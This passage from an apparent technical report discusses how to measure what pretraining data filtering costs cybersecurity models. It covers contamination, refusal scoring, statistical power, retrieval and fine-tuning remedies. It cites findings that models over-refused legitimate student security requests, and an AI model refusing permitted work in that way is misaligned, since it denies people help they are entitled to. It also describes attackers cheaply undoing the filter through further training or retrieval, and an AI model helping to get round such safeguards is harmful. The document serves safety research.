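The team could also have another language model extract the answers, as the standard harness does with GPT-5.4. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict in 99.6% of cases. On 120 deliberately difficult cases, people judged GPT-5.4 correct 94% of the time. That is probably accurate enough, provided its mistakes don't benefit one sibling more than the other. The team can check this by reading a sample of each sibling's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

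### When the unfiltered model remembers the test

Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is. In a filtering experiment, it also makes the filter look more harmful, because the filter removes the pages the test came from. For example, only the unfiltered model could have read the original CTI-TAA writeups, which name the attackers.

Suppose the unfiltered model has memorized the answers to 10% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right by skill, for a score of 64%. The filtered model has memorized none of the answers and gets 55% right by skill. Its score is nine points lower, but only five of those points reflect a loss of skill.

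Whether the other four points count as a loss depends on the task. A multiple-choice question that asks what T1053 stands for is meant to test whether the model remembers the ATT&CK page. For attribution, the unfiltered model should be able to use what it read about Copper Heron's attack on Harrow to recognise the group at the port operator. But remembering the name from the port operator's own report is useless to an analyst, who has to attribute the attack before anyone has published the answer.

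With the standard harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right group for 82% of the CTI-TAA reports but only 42% of AthenaBench's. By 2026, the CTI-TAA reports and their answers had been public for about two years, so memorization may explain part of the difference. AthenaBench's reports could also be harder.

Ovadia and colleagues took three steps to keep test items out of MiST's training data:

- They removed source records tied to test items, such as the CVE records used in CTIBench.
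- They avoided multiple-choice formats when they generated training text, so that the model wouldn't learn the habits of the tests.
- They deleted any training sample that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark's questions, answers or instructions, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

The procedure removed about 3.8% of the samples, most of them generated from MITRE pages and CVE records. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss paraphrases. For example, it would remove a sample that repeated the 13-word sentence "The installer registered a task named UpdateCheck that ran every morning at six," but keep one that said the installer had created UpdateCheck to start at six each morning. This matters for MiST because its training data included about 234,000 deliberate paraphrases of its sources. The team also does not describe removing the ATT&CK pages behind CTI-MCQ, and it had no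 control over the data Qwen3 was trained on before MiST's training began.

A filtering experiment should apply the same three steps to both models' data, but new test items are a better safeguard. These can be reports published after both models' training cutoffs or unpublished reports borrowed from a security firm. Ovadia and colleagues likewise recommend tests that are private or separated by date. But outsiders can't check a private test, and a public test stops being new once a later model trains on it.

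Comparing the gap on old items with the gap on new ones can give a rough estimate of how much memory contributes. If the filtered model is nine points behind on the old items and five behind on the new ones, about four points of the old-item gap probably come from remembered answers, assuming the two sets are otherwise alike. The comparison can be weak when there are few reports. For example, GPT-4 scored better at attribution on reports from before its cutoff, but chance could explain the difference.

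### Separating refusals from wrong answers

A refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. Scoring the models straight after pretraining mostly avoids this problem, because developers usually teach a model to refuse later.

Campbell and colleagues found that three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of student requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They call the two groups semantically equivalent but describe no matched pairs for this comparison, so riskier tasks may explain part of the gap. The models also refused more of the requests in which the user claimed to be an authorised defender (21.8% against 11.6%), although evaluators might expect such a claim to reduce refusals. When the team rewrote these requests without the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%.

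A filtered model might refuse less often than its sibling, because it fails to recognise that a question is about an attack. These invented results show how that could hide a loss:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Filtered model | 60% | 35% | 5% | 63% |

The ordinary scores are equal, but the filtered model is wrong much more often when it answers. The last column isn't a fair comparison either, because the unfiltered model may have refused the hardest questions. Evaluators should publish the first three columns for each model and also compare the models on the questions both answered. They can then ask the refused questions again in neutral language.

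Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious". This method can miscount, because a helpful answer about Harrow might call UpdateCheck a potentially malicious task. In a sample of 200 responses, 50% matched the search, while people judged 35% to be refusals. People should therefore check at least a sample of each model's responses.

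On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the option letters instead of having it write a reply. But this can raise or lower the score. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that it raised Gemma-4's score from 46% to 87% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 86% to 59%. A loss is therefore more convincing if it appears under both methods.

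### How small a drop a test can detect

Once the answers are marked fairly, the evaluator still has to rule out luck. Both models answer the same questions, so the questions that both get right or both get wrong reveal nothing about the difference between them. Only the disagreements count. Let u be the number of questions that only the unfiltered model gets right, f the number that only the filtered model gets right, and n the total. Then

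raw loss = (u − f) ÷ n

If filtering made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The evaluator can use McNemar's test to calculate how often u + f coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real answers did. By convention, the difference is significant if chance would produce a split that uneven less than 5% of the time.

The calculation depends on how often the two models disagree. Nobody has published that figure for a filtered model and its sibling, so the table assumes they disagree on 20% of the questions. Marks for every question are public for the five models that Alam and colleagues tested in 2024, but those models differ in far more than one filter. Some disagreement would come from guessing alone, because when two models guess independently on a four-option question, there is a 37.5% chance that exactly one is right.

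| | CTI-RCM | AthenaBench attribution | CTI-TAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Disagreements | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Least uneven significant split | 115 to 85 | 15 to 5 | 9 to 1 |
| Smallest significant drop | 3 points | 10 points | 16 points |
| Smallest drop detected 80% of the time | 4 points | 12 points | 17 points |

The last row is the one to use in planning. If the true drop is three points, the measured drop on CTI-RCM will be smaller than that about half the time, and the team will miss the real one.

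If the models disagreed on 30% of the questions, the figures in the last row would rise to about 5, 15 and 21 points. At 10% disagreement, they would fall to about 3 points on CTI-RCM and 8 on AthenaBench's attribution task. CTI-TAA would then have only five disagreements, and even if the unfiltered model were right on all five, the result would not be significant.

The gains from MiST's mid-training give a sense of scale, although a filter could cause larger or smaller changes. A loss the size of MiST's 7.1-point gain on CTI-RCM would be easy to detect. So would one of 15.7 points on AthenaBench's technique extraction, which has 500 questions and could detect about 6. A loss of 1.8 points, MiST's gain on attribution, would be invisible. With d for the share of disagreements and δ for the drop, both as fractions, the number of questions needed is roughly

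n = 7.85 × d ÷ δ²

For a drop of 1.8 points and 20% disagreement, that is about 4,800 attribution questions, or 48 times as many as AthenaBench has.

The coin-toss method only works for answers that are either right or wrong. For F1 or the average error in severity, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap, which Berriche and colleagues used to check their rankings. A program draws n questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculates both models' scores on them. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences between the two scores give the likely range for the loss. For CTI-MCQ, the program should draw source pages at random and include all the questions from each, because a model's answers to questions from the same ATT&CK page are likely to be right or wrong together. Treating those questions as independent would make the result look more certain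 than it is.

### Differences between training runs

Even a million questions could show only that one filtered model is worse than one unfiltered model. To attribute the gap to the filter, the team needs to know that the gap is larger than those between training runs of the same version with different seeds.

Let s be the typical spread (standard deviation) of scores between seeds and k the number of runs for each version. If the test is so long that chance in the questions no longer matters, the standard error of the average gap is

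s × √(2 ÷ k)

Suppose s is two points. The plan has three runs of each version for the small models, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. Because the team also has to estimate s from very few runs, the gap would have to reach about 4.5 points to be significant. With the two runs of each version planned for the large models, that threshold rises to 8.6 points. With ten runs, it falls to 1.9. A team with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from extra small models than from a longer test.

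Published averages over several runs don't always measure the variation between training runs. Ovadia and colleagues ran each benchmark five times with different seeds, but those seeds affected how the finished model sampled its words. The results therefore show how much one trained model's answers vary, and can't tell us how much MiST would change if it were trained again.

The pattern of losses across tasks can also help show whether filtering caused the difference. Across the ten models in the audit, a single dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in task scores, so a model that did well on one task generally did well on the others. If the filtered model is slightly worse at everything, including questions about railway accidents, an unlucky run is a likely explanation, but if it is worse only at attribution and technique extraction, the missing writeups are a better explanation.

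### Testing many tasks at once

The more tasks a team tests, the more likely it is to find a significant difference by luck. With five independent tasks and no real effect, the chance of at least one such difference at the 5% level is 23%. With the 23 tasks in the audit, it would be 69%. Real tasks overlap, which usually lowers these figures but doesn't remove the added risk of a false positive.

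The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tasks. With five tasks, a difference would pass only if chance alone would produce one that large at most 1% of the time. The smallest drop that CTI-RCM could reliably detect would then rise from about 4 points to 5. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest of the five probabilities with 5% ÷ 5, the next with 5% ÷ 4, and so on until one fails. If the probabilities were 0.4%, 1.2%, 3%, 20% and 60%, the first two would pass under Holm's method, but only the first would pass under the simple correction. The team could also name one or two main tasks before training starts, such as attribution and technique extraction, and treat the rest as exploratory.

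A result that isn't significant doesn't show that filtering is harmless. Suppose that on CTI-TAA the unfiltered model gets six questions right that the filtered model misses, and the filtered model gets four right that the unfiltered model misses. Chance could easily produce that four-point drop. But the approximate 95% interval runs from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 16, so the filter could still have removed a large part of the model's ability to recognise groups like Copper Heron.

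## Testing whether retrieval or further training restores the loss

The port operator's security firm could let a model search ATT&CK, or train it further on the firm's own old reports, so the model wouldn't have to work from memory alone. A model without either kind of help may lose far more from filtering than the firm would notice in practice.

The loss that remains after such help is the one that matters to defenders. If filtering lowers a model's score on technique extraction by 25 points, but by only two once the model can search ATT&CK, the firm has lost little except the effort of setting up the search. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for testing models with documents at hand. New vulnerabilities and reports appear daily, faster than anyone can retrain a model, so the paper considers retrieval a prerequisite for any working threat intelligence system.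 The score without help still matters to people who use a chatbot without tools, and it is the most direct measure of what the filter removed.

### What CTIConnect measured

Models usually look things up through retrieval-augmented generation. A program converts each document and the question into lists of numbers that roughly represent their meanings, then pastes the few documents closest to the question into the prompt.

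CTIConnect has 1,860 questions in nine tasks, and the documents come from CVE, CWE, CAPEC, ATT&CK and 321 reports by security companies and similar sources. The tasks form three groups:

- Four linking tasks connect an entry in one catalogue to an entry in another, such as a vulnerability to its weakness type.
- Two labelling tasks give a passage from a report and ask for the ATT&CK techniques or CWE weaknesses in it. The paper calls this "entity attribution", but it doesn't involve naming the attackers.
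- Three synthesis tasks combine several reports into a profile of a group, the history of a malware family, or an account of a campaign.

Cheng and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 691 of the questions. The models answered the linking and labelling questions closed-book, then with plain retrieval, then with retrieval tailored to the task. In tailored retrieval for linking, the model first rewrites the question in the vocabulary of the catalogue it will search. For labelling, the model splits the passage into separate actions and searches for each one. For synthesis, a program merges the aliases of groups and malware, then finds reports that share names with the first report. The table gives average scores.

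| Task | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | Tailored retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to weakness | 10% | 67% | 97% |
| Weakness to vulnerability | 2% | 61% | 94% |
| Attack pattern to technique | 6% | 69% | 98% |
| Weakness to attack pattern | 0% | 64% | 97% |
| Techniques in a report | 54% | 54% | 60% |
| Weaknesses in a report | 44% | 54% | 57% |
| Account of a campaign | not tested | 57% | 63% |
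| Profile of a group | not tested | 52% | 64% |
| History of a malware family | not tested | 35% | 39% |

Retrieval made a very large difference to linking but only a small one to labelling. Part of the reason is that a search may fail to match a report's wording to the catalogue's official terms. In plain retrieval, the right document ranked fourth on average for linking questions, between sixth and seventh for labelling, and ninth for synthesis. Such a system typically passes on only the top five documents.

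Retrieving irrelevant documents can also lower scores. On techniques, plain retrieval lowered GPT-5's score from 83% to 74%, while tailored retrieval raised it to 90%. Cheng and colleagues explain that each irrelevant catalogue entry in the prompt can directly become a wrong answer.

The linking gains are probably exaggerated. Qwen3-235B scored 10% closed-book on mapping vulnerabilities to weaknesses, but Ovadia and colleagues measured 71% for it on CTIBench's version of the same task. The paper doesn't explain the low scores. In a second table in its appendix, plain retrieval also scores 97% to 100% on two linking tasks where no model in the main results exceeded 75%. Retrieval still seems to help more with linking than with labelling.

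### Which filtering losses retrieval might repair

None of the ten models was a filtered model with an unfiltered sibling, so what follows is inference.

| What the filtered model lacks | Likely effect of retrieval |
|---|---|
| The identifier of a technique it understands | Repairs nearly all of the loss |
| Catalogue facts, such as the official mitigations | Repairs most of it |
| The history of a group that the report names | Repairs much of it, if the search handles aliases |
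| The ability to recognise a technique in a narrative | Repairs some of it |
| The ability to recognise a group from unnamed habits | Repairs little |

The last row concerns the port operator. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, retrieval linked a 2023 report on the Magniber ransomware to reports from 2017 and 2021, revealing six years of continuous activity. Those reports had names in common, but the malware at the port has a new name and a new address, so a search for names won't lead to Harrow. Someone has to notice that sending data out before office hours is worth searching for, and a model that has never read a writeup may not notice this.

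A filtered model could also be bad at searching. In the tailored versions of linking and labelling, the model under test writes its own search terms. If it has lost the connection between "starts again every morning" and persistence, it will search for the wrong thing. A company could avoid this by having another model prepare the documents in advance. Cheng and colleagues did so for synthesis, at a cost of about $24 for all 321 reports. A cheaper model did the same work for $1.40, with an average drop of less than two points.

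When the search fails, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. In a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5 still scored 42% with the wrong documents in its prompt, while the small Llama 3 8B scored 18%. A large filtered model would presumably use the right document as well as its unfiltered counterpart does, but without that document it might have little more knowledge of the removed subjects to rely on than Llama.

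### Training on the task

The other remedy is further training. Many threat intelligence questions have an official answer that a program can check. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) used this in *Minerva*, assembling 32,000 training examples for 16 tasks, on topics including weakness types, severity scores, techniques, mitigations and the attackers behind observed behaviour.

They trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from marks on its own attempts. The model writes eight answers to each question, and a program gives each a mark r between 0 and 1. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

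(r − average of the eight marks) ÷ standard deviation of the eight marks

If two of the eight answers are right and the other six score zero, each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

This could be a serious handicap for a filtered model. If p is the chance of a right answer on one attempt, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸. Suppose an unfiltered model recognises process hollowing on 20% of attempts and a filtered one on 1%. Over eight attempts, the unfiltered model will get at least one right answer to learn from 83% of the time, compared with 8% for the filtered model.

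Alam and colleagues added a step for questions where none of the model's eight answers is fully right. The program shows the official answer to a slowly updated copy of the model, which writes a short explanation for it. Other programs discard explanations that reveal that the answer was supplied or that make little sense. The model then trains on the best remaining explanation as if it had been a reply to the original question. This could teach a filtered model answers it would almost never have guessed, but it might also teach it fluent explanations that are false.

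The full method raised the average score across four models and 12 tests by 15.8 points, 4.3 points more than reinforcement learning without the extra step. The table shows two of the models on five of the tests, all from AthenaBench.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen3-4B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique extraction | 17% | 48% | 4% | 25% |
| Mitigations | 7% | 42% | 7% | 5% |
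| Weakness mapping | 48% | 69% | 46% | 60% |
| Severity | 76% | 88% | 77% | 80% |
| Knowledge test | 68% | 74% | 46% | 70% |

Some of the improvement comes from learning to answer in the required form. The smallest Llama model rose from 3% to 77% on severity, but giving every flaw the same typical score would do far better than 3%. Each model had only one training run per method, so the 4.3-point advantage might partly be luck.

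The results are still useful for measuring filters. After training, Qwen3-4B scored high enough on technique extraction that a loss would be visible, so a team limited to small models could train both the filtered and unfiltered siblings on the task before comparing them.

### A weaker starting point

How well a model learns a task also depends on what it knew before. Ovadia and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train MiST-8B and the ordinary Qwen3-8B to identify a weakness type from a description, identify it from code, and judge severity. MiST was more accurate at every checkpoint and had moved less from its starting point. They also trained both model families on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and the MiST models improved more at both sizes.

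If extra security text makes a model easier to specialise, removing security text might make it harder, but the evidence for this is indirect. MiST had also been through security fine-tuning, so its lead can't all be attributed to the extra pretraining text, and part of that lead existed before the model was specialised. Weakness mapping may also need little background knowledge, since the small RoBERTa classifier matched a security model on it.

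The best test of the idea with a filtered model comes from biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict hidden parts of proteins, much as text models predict words. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from some models' training data. They then compared an unfiltered model, a filtered one, and a filtered one later trained on the removed proteins, all with 3 billion parameters.

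All three models received the same fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of mutations. The team scored each model on how closely its ranking of mutations in viral proteins matched the laboratory results, with 1 being perfect agreement. The filtered model scored 0.063 below the unfiltered one when the fine-tuning data included both viral and other proteins, and 0.091 below it when the data included no viral proteins. The model that had trained on the removed proteins scored within 0.003 of the unfiltered model in both cases.

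The study also illustrates why both the filtered and unfiltered models need the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without viral data raised the filtered model's score from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. A team that fine-tuned only the filtered model would have thought the loss mostly repaired. But the unfiltered model improved too, so the gap between the two only narrowed from about 0.12 to 0.09.

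This suggests that in security, practice on analyst tasks would leave some of the loss, and training on the missing writeups would repair most of it. However, proteins are a distant analogy, and the team trained only one model of each kind.

### Attackers can restore the knowledge too

An attacker can do anything to a downloaded model that a defender can. If a security firm can restore the missing knowledge very cheaply, the filter offers little protection against anyone who has the weights.

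O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered biology models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost only about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text. In their largest protein model, recovering the lost ability to predict viral proteins took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, at a cost of $47 to $79.

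The evidence on larger models is mixed. In the protein models, the cost of recovery rose steeply with size, from under $2 at 150 million parameters. The share of the original training data needed for recovery also rose, which Maiwald and colleagues say is contrary to what Rathi and Radford found for text models. Maiwald and colleagues also say that Rathi and Radford agreed with O'Brien and colleagues that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after pretraining.

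These prices don't include the work of finding the text or the skill needed to train a model. Those requirements would stop some attackers. In security, finding the text may be the smaller obstacle because intrusion writeups are public, though working exploit code for a particular flaw can be harder to get.

Retrieval has the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined retrieval with further training. Circuit breaking might also be a poor choice for security. A model that scrambles harmful text could fail to read the Harrow writeup, so defenders as well as attackers would lose the benefit of retrieval.

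Scores measured without retrieval or further training can exaggerate both a filter's harm to defenders and its protection against attackers, because either group may be able to restore some of what the filter removed. A filter is most attractive if defenders can recover what they need from catalogues and writeups while attackers still lack something harder to find. A developer that hosts its model has more control over this than one that releases the weights, because it can see the prompts and decide who may train the model further.

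### A second model for vetted users

A developer could publish the filtered model and keep a more knowledgeable one for defenders it has vetted. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run yields both versions if the developer stores dangerous knowledge in a separable part of the model, as Roland and colleagues did with their modules.

Without such modules, the developer could pretrain a second, unfiltered model. At the chip price and speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume, this would cost roughly $75,000 for a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues', with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. Running ten thousand chips for a month, a modest amount for a leading commercial model, would cost about $29 million at the same price. By comparison, filtering took O'Brien and colleagues less than 1% of the computing used for training.

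It would be far cheaper to continue training the filtered model on the removed text, as an attacker would. In the protein study, this restored the lost skill and only slightly weakened others. The 650-million-parameter model closed a gap of about 0.4 in prediction error on viral proteins, while its error on other proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026. Nobody has shown that further training also restores threat intelligence skills.

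The developer also has to test and update two models, check applicants, and guard the second model's weights, and this work may cost more than the computing. Harrow's small security staff might never apply for access. Ovadia and colleagues note that organisations with sensitive data often have to run models on their own machines, so some vetted users would need a copy of the weights, and any copy could leak. A hosted second model would serve a large security company well, but a developer shouldn't assume that everyone else loses nothing from the filter.

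### Reporting three costs

The evaluator should score both siblings in three conditions and report the gap in each:

- **Bare cost:** Neither model has documents or further training.
- **Retrieval cost:** Both models can search the same documents with the same program. The documents should include the catalogues and old writeups, but not the reports from which the test questions came.
- **Adapted cost:** Both models receive the same fine-tuning, with the same examples and number of steps, and answer without documents.

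The results might look like this, in invented numbers:

| | Techniques, unfiltered | Techniques, filtered | Cost | Attribution, unfiltered | Attribution, filtered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 60% | 35% | 25 points | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| With retrieval | 72% | 66% | 6 points | 54% | 43% | 11 points |
| After fine-tuning | 75% | 68% | 7 points | 57% | 48% | 9 points |

Without retrieval, technique extraction seems to lose about twice as much as attribution. With retrieval, attribution loses more. A firm that already searches ATT&CK would therefore care more about the 11-point loss on attribution, which retrieval barely reduces. The evaluator should also avoid comparing the filtered model with retrieval (66%) to the unfiltered model without it (60%), because that would make the filter look like an improvement.

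If the filtered model still scores much lower than the unfiltered one when both can use retrieval, the evaluator can paste the right document into both models' prompts. If this closes the gap, the filtered model was searching poorly, which a company can work around. Otherwise, it can't make full use of what it reads.

The fine-tuning needs two versions, as in the protein study. The first uses examples that have passed through the same filter as the pretraining data, to show how much of the loss ordinary practice restores. The second also includes the writeups that the filter removed, as a security firm with an archive would. The report should state how much money and staff time each remedy took, since Harrow may not be able to afford one that such a firm considers trivial.

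The offensive test needs the same three conditions, with attackers' manuals and exploit code among the documents and training examples. Suppose the filtered model breaks into 10% of the practice machines on its own and 35% after $50 of further training, while the unfiltered model breaks into 40%. If anyone can download the filtered model, the developer should weigh the defenders' losses against five points of protection instead of 30.
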